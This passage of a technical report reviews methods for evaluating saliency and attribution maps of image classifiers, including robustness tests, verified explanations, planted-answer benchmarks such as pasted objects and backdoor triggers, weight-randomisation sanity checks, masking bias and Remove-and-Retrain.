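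The correlation may come from the digits instead of the explanations. The network trained with larger changes had higher average scores, which suggests that these scores were not divided by c(∅). A clearly written digit is probably far from any other label on all three networks, and this alone would produce a correlation. The experiment also used only LIME, so it does not show that two methods would keep the same order when the network changes, which is what matters for comparing maps.

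### Measuring robustness inside and outside the explanation

In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh and colleagues attack the explanation's pixels in one test and all the other pixels in a second. The second test measures the same quantity as c-Eval. They repeat both tests with the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 45% of the pixels as the explanation, and compute the area under each test's curve. This removes the need to choose a single explanation size, but the score then depends on a method's performance over nearly half the ranking.

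They chose small adversarial changes because masking is biased against pixels that already have the replacement value. Their table of results includes these averages over 100 pictures from each collection:

| Method | MNIST, outside (higher is better) | MNIST, inside (lower is better) | ImageNet, outside | ImageNet, inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 82.81 | 31.62 | 43.97 |
| Gradient saliency | 88.00 | 91.72 | 27.13 | 45.53 |
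| Integrated Gradients | 85.98 | 91.97 | 26.01 | 46.28 |
| SHAP | 75.48 | 101.49 | 18.25 | 60.02 |
| Random order | 64.44 | 193.75 | 17.98 | 56.11 |

Gradient saliency beats SHAP in every column, as the linear formula would predict. SHAP's ranking on ImageNet is about as good as a random order, even though SHAP stood out as the best method in the c-Eval experiments.

One likely reason is that Hsieh and colleagues used a baseline of zero, which is black for MNIST, so SHAP could give no credit to the black pixels that make up most of each picture. In the c-Eval experiments, SHAP was the only method to mark the black gap at the top of a 4, which would turn the digit into a 9 if filled. With a black baseline, SHAP could not have marked that gap, so the two studies probably tested different versions of SHAP. They also used different networks, attacks and explanation sizes, so the baseline may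 not be the only reason.

Greedy-AS, the paper's own method, builds an explanation specifically to do well on these tests. In each round, it tries 5,000 random sets of the remaining pixels, fits a linear regression to the results and adds the 5% of pixels with the best coefficients. It tests sets because some pixels are important only in combination. A simpler version that evaluated each pixel separately scored 83.57 on MNIST in the outside test, below gradient saliency.

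Greedy-AS should win the test it optimises, so Hsieh and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests with random replacement values. Greedy-AS came first in three of the four image comparisons. SHAP won the deletion test on ImageNet, which they suspect was due to pixels that are easy to exploit but mean nothing to a person. The same may be true of Greedy-AS, since it looks for the pixels most vulnerable to attack. They reply that its maps mostly lie on the objects, but this is only evidence that the maps look plausible.

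They also argue that an explanation that withstands the worst small change should withstand masking, since masking is another change. This holds only if the masked image is within the tested distance of the original. Blackening 90% of a mid-grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels changes it by about 184, hundreds of times more than the 0.63 in the c-Eval example.

### Why explanations and adversarial examples determine each other

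*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) uses logic to make this relationship exact. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a prediction, whatever values the other features take. A counterexample is a minimal set that guarantees a different prediction. The paper proves that any explanation and any counterexample require different values for at least one feature. Otherwise some input would match both, and the classifier would have to give it two different predictions.

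The example is a set of rules that predicts whether a customer will wait for a seat at a restaurant. The prediction "wait" has two explanations and three counterexamples, and the table shows the feature on which each explanation conflicts with each counterexample.

| | Not a weekend, and number of customers is not "some" | Wait over 60 minutes | Number of customers is not "some", and expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
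| **"Some" customers, and wait not over 60 minutes** | Customers | Wait | Customers |
| **Weekend, not expensive, and wait not over 60 minutes** | Weekend | Wait | Price |

Given the complete list of explanations, one can compute all the counterexamples, and vice versa. To find the adversarial example nearest to a particular input, one takes the closest counterexample and leaves the remaining features unchanged.

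These explanations apply to every possible input, whereas an attribution map concerns one picture. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a related result for a single input. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the label if their values stay fixed. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the label while all others stay fixed. Each abductive explanation is a minimal set that contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and the same is true with the roles reversed.

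*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) and *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) cover the version in which changes must stay within a stated distance of the original image. If an attack succeeds within that distance, the pixels it changes contain a contrastive explanation, so any abductive explanation must include at least one of the changed pixels.

In the four-pixel classifier, suppose each pixel can move by at most 0.1. Changing D then lowers the score by up to 0.6, E and F by up to 0.4 each, and G by up to 0.1. The margin is 0.95, so changing D and E can alter the label, as can changing D and F, but changing E, F and G together cannot. The contrastive explanations are therefore {D, E} and {D, F}. The abductive explanations are the sets that contain a pixel from each of these and no unnecessary pixels, which are {D} and {E, F}. Holding D fixed limits the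 drop in score to 0.9, and holding E and F fixed limits it to 0.7, both less than the margin.

c-Eval can be read in the same way. If an explanation's true score is r, every adversarial example closer than r must change at least one of its pixels.

The pixel sets used to measure explanation size offer a much weaker guarantee, because they only have to keep the label with one particular baseline. Kelly and Chockler close this gap in theory by requiring a set to keep the label for every possible replacement of the other pixels. A minimal set of this kind is the same as an abductive explanation, and it overlaps with every necessary set for any classifier. Sets tested with a single baseline are certain to have this overlap only if the classifier is monotonic. But Kelly and Chockler's experiments replace all masked pixels with zero, so the sets they compute lack the stronger guarantee.

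Kelly and Chockler consider logic-based explanations unsuitable for image classifiers because, they argue, computing such explanations effectively requires a monotonic or linear model. Work on verification has since weakened this objection, but so far only for small images.

### What a proof adds

When an attack fails to change the label, another attack might still succeed. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change within a stated range can alter the label. For each other label, it computes a lower bound on the gap between the original label's score and that label's score over all permitted images. If every bound is above zero, no permitted change can alter the label. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, according to whether the input to one of the network's ReLUs is positive or negative, and computes tighter bounds for each. Each further round of splitting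 can double the number of cases, so the time needed can grow exponentially.

An attack gives an upper bound on a c-Eval score, and a proof gives a lower bound. In the Bernese mountain dog example, the attack showed that the central square's score is at most 0.6154. To prove that LIME's explanation was better, a verifier would have to show that no change of up to 0.6154 outside that explanation alters the prediction. Hsieh and colleagues considered using verifiers for their measure but found that they were too slow and that their bounds were often far from the true value.

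*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives the usual definition of a verified explanation. A set of pixels is sufficient if the label stays the same however the other pixels change within the allowed range, and minimal if removing any one pixel would make it insufficient. To find such a set, the software starts with the whole picture and tries letting the pixels vary one at a time. If the verifier proves that the label cannot change, the pixel stays free. Otherwise, it remains in the explanation.

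If no single pixel can be released from the explanation, no group can be either, because fixing more pixels only reduces the permitted changes. Masking tests lack this guarantee, so checking pixels one at a time can miss a smaller sufficient set there. The result may still not be the smallest explanation, because the order in which the software tries the pixels affects which explanation it returns. In the four-pixel classifier, releasing D first leads to {E, F}, while releasing E and F first leads to {D}, and both explanations come with a proof.

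Another problem is that verifiers usually have a time limit, and the standard procedure keeps a feature in the explanation if the verifier runs out of time on it. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives an example with a small network trained on breast cancer data, which has nine input features. The verifier proved that the first five could change safely and found a change to the sixth that altered the prediction. It ran out of time on the seventh and ninth, and proved the eighth safe. The explanation therefore contains the sixth, seventh and ninth features, although the seventh and ninth may not be needed.

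They propose to list unresolved features separately and let them keep changing during later checks. In the example, the verifier then found ways to alter the prediction when checking the eighth and ninth features, leaving only the seventh unresolved. The resulting explanation has four features instead of three, but it distinguishes the features for which the verifier found a way to alter the prediction from the one whose check merely took too long.

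### The size of the networks

According to De Palma and colleagues, the best kind of verified explanation was previously hard to compute unless the network had only tens of ReLUs or very few inputs. Their program, FaVeX, tests pixels in batches where possible and reuses work from earlier proofs. They applied it to a network with about 230,000 ReLUs that classifies MNIST digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

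In the digit example, the standard explanation covered so much of the picture that it was nearly useless to a reader. The pixels with a known way to alter the label covered only a small part and corresponded to a recognisable change in the digit's shape. But fixing only those pixels does not guarantee that the label stays the same, since the unresolved pixels must also stay fixed.

*FAME* (2026) measures how much larger its verified explanations could be, at worst, than truly minimal ones, by combining a search for adversarial examples with an earlier verification tool, VeriX+. This would help a researcher tell whether a large explanation is due to the classifier or to the limits of the proof.

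The networks used to compare attribution methods are much larger than the MNIST network. VGG16, which Sun and colleagues used to test DeepCover, has about 13.5 million ReLUs, nearly 60 times as many, and its input images have about 150,000 colour values instead of 784. The MNIST network also came from research on training networks to be easier to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to verify.

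The range also limits what a proof covers. With a range of 0.25, a verifier does not check what happens when a white pixel turns black, which is a change of 1. Masking the pixels outside a verified explanation can therefore change the predicted label, even though the proof is correct.

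## Tests in which the right answer is planted

Researchers can construct a picture or a classifier so that they know in advance which pixels determine the classification. They then compute a map and check whether its top-ranked pixels are the planted ones. Explanation size, the blackening test and c-Eval, by contrast, rank maps without any record of which pixels the classifier used.

The usual score is intersection over union, or IoU, which is another name for the Jaccard index:

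IoU = pixels in both sets / pixels in at least one of the sets

Suppose the planted object covers 100 pixels, and 60 of the map's top 100 pixels lie on it. Then 60 pixels are in both sets and 140 are in at least one, so the IoU is 60/140, or about 0.43. With sets of this size, an IoU of 0.5 requires at least 67 shared pixels, and an IoU of 0.7 requires at least 83.

### The red panda test

Sun and colleagues pasted part of a picture of a red panda onto randomly chosen photographs. Their test set has 1,000 of these composites, all of which both MobileNet and VGG16 label "red panda". They reasoned that the explanation for the label must lie within the pasted pixels. They then compared between 1% and 100% of each tool's top-ranked pixels with the panda. The table shows the share of pictures on which each tool reached a given IoU.

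| Tool | IoU of at least 0.5 | At least 0.6 | At least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCover | 76.7% | 54.9% | 9.8% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 70.7% | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| RISE | 55.8% | 42.9% | 25.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sun and colleagues count an IoU of 0.5 as a success, which puts DeepCover first. With a cut-off of 0.7, RISE succeeds more than twice as often as DeepCover. DeepCover finds the panda's approximate position more often, but RISE more often matches its outline closely. Because the ranking depends on the cut-off, the test does not establish that DeepCover's maps are better in general. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites evidence from medical imaging that an arbitrary cut-off can dramatically change how results look, and notes that few researchers have studied this problem for attribution maps.

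The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because all 1,000 pictures test the same label, though a lead of six points on that many pictures is unlikely to be chance. Sun and colleagues do not explain why Grad-CAM failed on every picture. Its coarse grid makes it hard to match an outline, but that alone would not be expected to cause a failure every time.

A more basic difficulty is that the classifier may not use the whole panda. Suppose the pasted piece covers 1,000 pixels, but the classifier recognises the animal from 300 pixels on its face. A faithful map would rank those 300 first and would not need to rank the rest of the panda above the background. The IoU between those 300 pixels and the pasted piece would be 0.3, and it would fall as more pixels were added in arbitrary order. A map that marked the whole animal would pass the test despite being less faithful.

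Sun and colleagues call the pasted piece an "explanation", which suggests they chose a small sufficient set, but they do not show that both classifiers depend on all of it. If they used DeepCover to choose the piece, its shape would also favour DeepCover.

A classifier might also respond to the cut edge, where the fur contrasts with its new surroundings. The pixels just outside the panda would then matter too, but IoU would count them as mistakes. Pasting in a piece of the same shape with different content would show how much the edge contributes.

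### Backdoor triggers and bounding boxes

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a classifier. The classifier works normally unless a particular mark, the trigger, appears in the picture. A backdoor makes a stronger test than the pasted panda because the attacker created the only connection between the trigger and the label.

Sun and colleagues tested DeepCover on a version of the face classifier VGG Face that contained a backdoor. The top-ranked 8% of pixels had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.6 with the trigger, and the IoU was at least 0.5 for 80% of the triggers. They ran no other tool, so the result shows that DeepCover can find a trigger but not that it finds triggers better than other tools do.

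In their example, the trigger is a square in the lower right corner. If it is in the same place in every picture, a map that always marked that corner would get an excellent score without using the classifier. Sun and colleagues also conclude that only a small part of each trigger causes the hidden behaviour, in which case the whole trigger is not the right answer.

They also tested object localization on ordinary photographs by comparing the box around the labelled object with the same number of top-ranked pixels. DeepCover again did best. This is weaker evidence because nobody planted the object, and the classifier may have relied on the background. The box also counts some background pixels as correct. For example, a round object that touches all four sides of a square box fills only 79% of it.

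*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of saliency maps for mammograms, checks whether the classifier uses the lesion a doctor marked. It fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and records how far the classifier's score drops. It then subtracts the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. A positive result means the classifier relies on the lesion more than on random tissue. This check makes a map's overlap with the doctor's markings more informative, but it does not show which pixels of the lesion matter.

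### Small adversarial changes as the planted answer

An adversarial attack can also plant an answer. If an attacker changes only one region and the label changes, that region must have caused the new label.

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, started with 112 of their own photographs, so none could have been in the classifier's training data. They divided each photograph into regions by colour and attacked up to ten regions separately, each time until Inception-v3 labelled the picture "wolf spider". This produced 608 adversarial examples. Because the same photograph appears with different regions attacked, a map cannot do well just by marking whatever stands out.

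LIME, guided backpropagation and gradient saliency were ranked by IoU at each of 20 explanation sizes per picture. LIME's average rank was 1.36, against 2.06 for guided backpropagation and 2.58 for gradient saliency. Gradient saliency came last even though the attack uses gradients. All three methods found the attacked region better than a random choice of pixels did.

Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, object that this design favours LIME because each attack changed only a compact region. LIME marks whole segments, whereas gradient methods often scatter their scores over the picture. To make the comparison fairer, they let the attack change the whole picture and averaged the absolute pixel scores within each segment.

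They then added to the original picture only the part of the adversarial change that lay in a map's top three segments. If those segments were responsible for the new label, the label should change. The table shows how often it did, for superpixels (patches of similar pixels) and for a grid of 16 squares.

| Network and segments | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Gradient saliency | Guided backpropagation |
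|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, superpixels | 68.5% | 52.2% | 57.8% | 60.2% |
| ResNet-50, superpixels | 44.7% | 27.2% | 27.1% | 36.2% |
| Inception-v3, superpixels | 40.9% | 28.1% | 26.5% | 27.9% |
| AlexNet, squares | 41.1% | 38.9% | 41.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, squares | 17.5% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| Inception-v3, squares | 15.1% | 15.0% | 14.5% | 13.0% |

LIME has a clear lead with superpixels, but the lead almost disappears with squares. The rates are also lower with squares, partly because each picture had only about 11 superpixels, so three of them covered more of the picture.

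Hoedt and colleagues compared the maps with a simple rule that picks the segments the attack changed most. Every method at least roughly matched this rule on photographs, but LIME did worse than the rule on a program that detects singing in music.

In another experiment, they altered only the most heavily changed segment and kept the pictures where this changed the label. On Inception-v3, the methods usually missed the altered segment. Guessing among 16 squares would succeed only 6% of the time, so a method could miss most altered segments and still do much better than chance. But a user who needs to find the altered region could not rely on these maps.

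Hoedt and colleagues conclude that the maps fail to find the relevant parts of the picture. However, the region that changed the label need not be the region that most supports the new label. For example, a linear classifier could label a picture "wolf spider" when the contributions of two regions add up to more than zero, and "flower" otherwise.

| Region | Contribution before the attack | After the attack |
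|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Q | −3.2 | −2.9 |
| Total | −0.2 (flower) | 0.1 (wolf spider) |

The attack altered only Q, so a map must mark Q to pass the test. But P supplies all the positive evidence for "wolf spider", and a Shapley map would correctly rank P first. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that pixels outside the attacked region can contribute to both labels. A map of the difference between the two pictures would suit this test better than a map of the altered picture alone.

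### Adversarial patches

In *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?*, Lin, Shafiee and colleagues (2019) used adversarial patches, which are visible stickers designed to make a classifier predict a chosen label. A patch is a more natural planted answer than a slight change to the image because the patch dominates the picture and supplies most of the evidence for the new label. The researchers placed patches of five sizes at random positions and angles on 410 ImageNet photographs and kept the cases where ResNet-50 predicted the chosen label.

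The average IoU between the patch and the region each method marked was 0.4% to 1.5% for LIME, depending on the patch size. It was 2.9% to 3.5% for SHAP and 1.8% to 2.6% for Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. GSInquire did best, with 13.9% to 20.0%.

The researchers had an interest in this result. All six were affiliated with the company DarwinAI, and two of them, Shafiee and Alexander Wong, co-wrote the earlier paper they cite for GSInquire. This makes independent replication more important, though it does not make the measurements wrong.

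The scores also depend on how much of the picture a method marks. If a method marks only 1% of a picture and the patch covers 20%, its IoU cannot exceed 5%, even if every marked pixel is on the patch. If the patch and the marked region each covered 20% of the picture, the overlap expected by chance would give an IoU of about 11%. LIME's score is far below that, so its marked regions were probably very small or mostly off the patch. LIME came last here but first in both studies of small adversarial changes, which shows how much the result depends on the type of attack and on how researchers turn a map into a region.

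### Synthetic pictures

Researchers can control the planted answer more tightly if they also design the training data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes pictures of filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The classifier has to name the shape. The background carries no information about the label, so the paper treats any credit for background pixels as an error. Some shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for methods that produce coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM.

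A classifier can make good use of a pixel that contains no information about the label by itself. Suppose pixel 1 is the signal plus some noise, and pixel 2 is the same noise alone. The classifier needs pixel 2, which it subtracts from pixel 1 to recover the signal. A pixel like pixel 2 is called a suppressor.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) deliberately includes suppressors. It places four-block shapes, like Tetris pieces, on noisy backgrounds. In one version, smoothing makes the noise around a shape similar to the noise on it, so a classifier can use the surrounding pixels to filter out noise. The right answer is still the shape alone. A second dataset contains 7,500 brain scans of 128 by 128 pixels with artificial lesions.

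This benchmark counts credit for a suppressor as a false positive. As with the three-pixel model, whether that is right depends on what the map should measure. It is reasonable if the map should show where the information about the label is. If the map should show what the classifier used, the suppressor belongs in it, and the benchmark would penalize a faithful method.

Results on synthetic pictures may not carry over to photographs. A classifier that distinguishes circles from squares needs little besides the outline, whereas a classifier for dog breeds can combine fur, ears, body shape and background. A method that finds one isolated shape could still divide credit badly among several interacting features. Poor performance is more informative, because a method that misses the evidence in a simple case should not be trusted on a harder one without good reason.

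### Randomizing the network's weights

Researchers can also plant an answer without choosing any pixels. If they destroy what a network has learned, a map that reflects that learning must change. Adebayo and colleagues replace a network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and compare the new map with the original after each layer. They also train a copy of the network on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compare its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

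Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed these checks. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized. A map that stays the same after this change cannot reveal a fault in the model. Passing the checks proves much less than failing them, because a map of fresh random noise would also pass.

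Sun and colleagues say DeepCover satisfies this requirement because its explanations changed as a network trained. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a few example pictures, and the test is less demanding than scrambling the network's weights.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In the maps for a picture of a bird, the outline remained visible after several layers had random weights, but the scores changed sign. The result of the test therefore depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, which found that Integrated Gradients passes when the signs are kept.

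*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) traces the remaining similarity to multiplying by the input, which copies the picture's structure into the map. With a black baseline, for example, black pixels score zero whatever the weights are, so those parts of the maps always look alike.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the pictures can also cause a method to fail. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so both a trained and a random network may produce a map of it. They therefore built tasks with two objects in each picture, where only one determined the label. When they placed a small picture of an espresso beside one of a baboon and trained a network to name the espresso, guided backpropagation marked the espresso. When the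 network had random weights, guided backpropagation marked both objects. They compared the maps by eye on example pictures, so the result shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model but doesn't measure how accurately it reflects the model.

Binder and colleagues raise two objections to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One concerns the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps. SSIM includes the factor

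(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 0.05 and C is 0.001, two identical maps give 1. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so they give 0.01. The test treats low similarity as good, so noise gets nearly the best possible score. This favours gradient maps, which are often noisy.

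Their other objection is that random weights in the upper layers do not erase the signals from lower layers. If one group of signals from a lower layer is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the probability that random weights would give the weaker group the larger contribution is at most about 3%. The same parts of the picture therefore tend to dominate before and after randomization, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Networks such as ResNet also have connections that skip layers and carry signals past the randomized weights.

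Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than gradient methods in tests that randomized the network's weights, but better in tests that covered parts of the picture with a blurred copy. Several of them had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation. The researchers concede that covering parts of a picture is also an imperfect test. They accept that a map should respond to the weights, but recommend randomization only as a yes-or-no test.

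In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the check in two ways. The first averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before the comparison. This made gradient methods look worse, but the largest SSIM gap between methods on VGG16 fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise accounts for a small part of that gap. The second replaces the pixel-by-pixel comparison with a measure of entropy, which is how varied the scores in a map are. It computes the relative increase in entropy after all the weights are randomized, so a rise from 3.0 to 3.6 gives 0.2. No method was consistently best across the networks and datasets they tried.

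A small modification can also make a method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients for all the labels and sets a pixel's score to zero unless the pixel favours the chosen label over the others. This change lets both gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation pass. The paper suggests that the change may also improve the maps, but passing the check is not evidence that it does. The paper also calls for subtler checks that disturb the network less.

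Researchers still use randomization in 2026, though more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism and compares pixel rankings and the direction of edges instead. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report at least one randomization check and a separate measure of faithfulness.

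## What happens when a classifier sees a masked image

Explanation size, the blackening test and the deletion test all alter the image, often until most of it is a single colour, whereas randomization checks alter the network. A classifier trained on photographs has had no images like this in its training data. If the label changes, the masking may have removed information the classifier needed, or the image may be so unlike the training photographs that the new label means little.

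A test can avoid strange pictures by making only small changes. In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) show a photograph that was a distance of 57,994 from the original after the deletion test removed half of its pixels. They measure distance as Vu and colleagues do, but with colour values from 0 to 255. Their own test stays within a distance of 250. It uses the map as a linear formula to predict how the label's score responds to small changes, then checks the predictions. Like other tests based on small changes, it favours gradient methods.

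Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a classifier loses because masked images are unfamiliar, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 labelled 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still contained enough information to label most of the pictures, but the original network had not learned to use it in that form.

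### How masking changes the predictions

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs to see which labels a network would predict. When they removed half of each picture at random, ResNet-50 tended to predict a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because it was responding to the pattern of black squares. The researchers call this effect missingness bias.

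Removing the least salient squares first also changed the label quickly, so losing important evidence is unlikely to be the main cause. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, the new labels had little to do with the original ones in meaning. Inception-v3 behaved similarly, as did VGG16, the type of network Sun and colleagues used to test DeepCover. An explanation size measured on such a network may partly reflect how many pixels must be visible to keep the black squares from changing the label.

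Jain and colleagues then tested whether masking the top-ranked squares could distinguish good maps from bad ones. They ranked the squares in four ways: with LIME on the network itself, with LIME on a copy trained from a different random start, with LIME on a network with a different architecture, and at random. On ResNet-50, masking the top-ranked squares changed the label at about the same rate for all four rankings.

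This doesn't prove the test was at fault, because LIME also works by masking and its scores may have been poor. Samek and colleagues tested methods that don't rely on masking and found that these usually beat a random order. But when even a random ranking changes the label quickly, a good ranking can't score much better.

### How the replacement value changes the result

Suppose a photograph shows a black dog on snow, and a map correctly ranks the dog's pixels first. If the deletion test uses black as the baseline value, masking the dog changes nothing. The label stays the same until the test reaches the snow, so the map gets a poor score. Explanation size has the same problem, because the software starts with a black picture and restoring the dog's pixels leaves it black. The dog appears only when enough snow surrounds it, so a map that ranked the snow first could do better.

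No single colour works for every picture. White would hide this dog but have no effect on a white one. Grey would change the dog's pixels but leave a grey shape of a dog on the snow, which the classifier might still recognise.

Jain and colleagues repeated their measurements, filling the masked areas with the mean colour, one random colour per picture, or a random colour for each pixel. The results closely matched those for black. Filling the areas with a blurred version of the picture reduced the bias but did not remove it. The researchers could still roughly tell what a picture showed even when they blurred all of it, so a label may stay the same under this kind of masking because blurring removes too little information.

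Those results are averages over thousands of pictures, but individual maps depended heavily on the baseline colour. LIME produced maps for ResNet-50 with each of eight baseline colours. Across all 28 pairs of colours, the top-ranked squares agreed hardly more than those of random maps would.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) directly compare fillings in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels, and a network with 84.5% accuracy. The table shows the network's accuracy after they removed the pixels ranked highest by a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over noisy copies of the picture. The last column gives the accuracy of new networks trained on the altered pictures.

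| Filling | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed | 50% removed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 44.1% | 14.7% | 10.9% | 75.0% |
| Average of neighbours plus noise | 67.7% | 45.6% | 24.6% | 67.5% |
| Content from a generative network | 74.5% | 66.6% | 25.5% | 70.7% |

The original network's accuracy ranged from 14.7%, which is close to guessing, to 66.6% with the same half of the pixels missing. The first row alone would lead a reader to conclude that the map had covered nearly all the evidence, but the third row suggests that most of it remained in the image.

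### Retraining the classifier after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution is Remove and Retrain, or ROAR, which makes masked pictures familiar to the classifier before testing it on them:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training picture and every test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the top-ranked 10% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
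4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A lower accuracy means a better map, because removing its top-ranked pixels destroyed more of the information about the label.

Hooker and colleagues applied this test to 18 ways of computing a map on three image datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal, and no better than an edge-detecting filter that doesn't use the network. Averaging the maps of 15 noisy copies of a picture, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. Squaring the scores before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random.

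The result for gradients applies to scores that keep their sign. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores without averaging, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Gradient saliency, as defined at the start of this report, ignores the sign, so it is closer to the squared version.

Another retraining test kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest, which is the closest retraining equivalent of explanation size. It barely separated the attribution methods. Networks can learn to label most ImageNet pictures from a random tenth of the pixels, so many different rankings can supply enough information.

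ROAR requires a lot of computation. The experiment trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in total. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four graphics processors to train one ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At that rate, the 900 ImageNet networks would take about two years on the same four processors. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used CIFAR-10 for its ROAR test because eight methods, five levels of removal and three repetitions required 120 rounds of training, too many for ImageNet.

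### What retraining measures

The retrained network is a different model from the one the map explains. Suppose the original classifier recognises Pembrokes by the grass they stand on, and a faithful map ranks the grass first. ROAR removes the grass and trains a new network, which can learn to recognise the dog instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so ROAR gives the faithful map a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, more than how well it describes a particular model.

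Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ and that redundant evidence can hide a good ranking. But they argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. They measure accuracy at several levels of removal because it should drop sharply once the last copy of some redundant evidence is removed. In the Pembroke example, though, accuracy drops only after both the grass and the dog are removed, and at that point a map that ranked the dog first and the grass second could get the same score.

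An artificial example supports retraining. Each input has 16 numbers, only four of which carry information about the label, so the worst possible ranking puts the other 12 first. Removing those 12 without retraining quickly reduced the model's accuracy, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until informative numbers were removed.

However, the original model probably did use the other 12 numbers. The formula for the data is

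x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

where z determines the label, a is non-zero only for the four informative numbers, and η is random noise that all 16 share in proportions d. The shared noise is about ten times as strong as the signal. A linear model fitted to these data will normally use the 12 uninformative numbers to cancel it, so they are suppressors, like the second pixel in the example of signal and noise in the previous section. Removing them without retraining leaves the noise uncancelled. The fall in accuracy therefore reflects something real about the original model, whereas retraining shows which numbers are needed to predict the label.

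### Reading the label from the mask

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the mask. Rong and colleagues give the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the software covers it with grey. The new network can then identify the side from the position of the grey area, so its accuracy remains perfect and the good map gets the worst possible score.

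They separate the two sources of information with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here I is mutual information (the amount of information one quantity gives about another), C is the label, M is the mask and x′ is the picture after filling. The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the information about the label that the filled picture adds once the mask is known, the second is the information about the label in the mask alone, and the third is the information about the label that the mask adds once the filled picture is known.

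In the left-or-right task, the mask alone reveals 1 bit, which is enough to determine the answer. If the covered object was the only evidence, the first term is zero. With grey filling, the network can detect where the mask is, so the third term is also zero and the total is 1 bit. A perfect filling would hide the mask completely, making the third term 1 bit and the total zero, which is correct for a picture with no evidence left.

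To find out how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks from eight attribution methods, without the pictures. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the complete pictures. This kind of leak would explain why retrained networks in the table of fillings did better with the mean colour than with the neighbours' average, even though a constant colour contains no information about the missing pixels.

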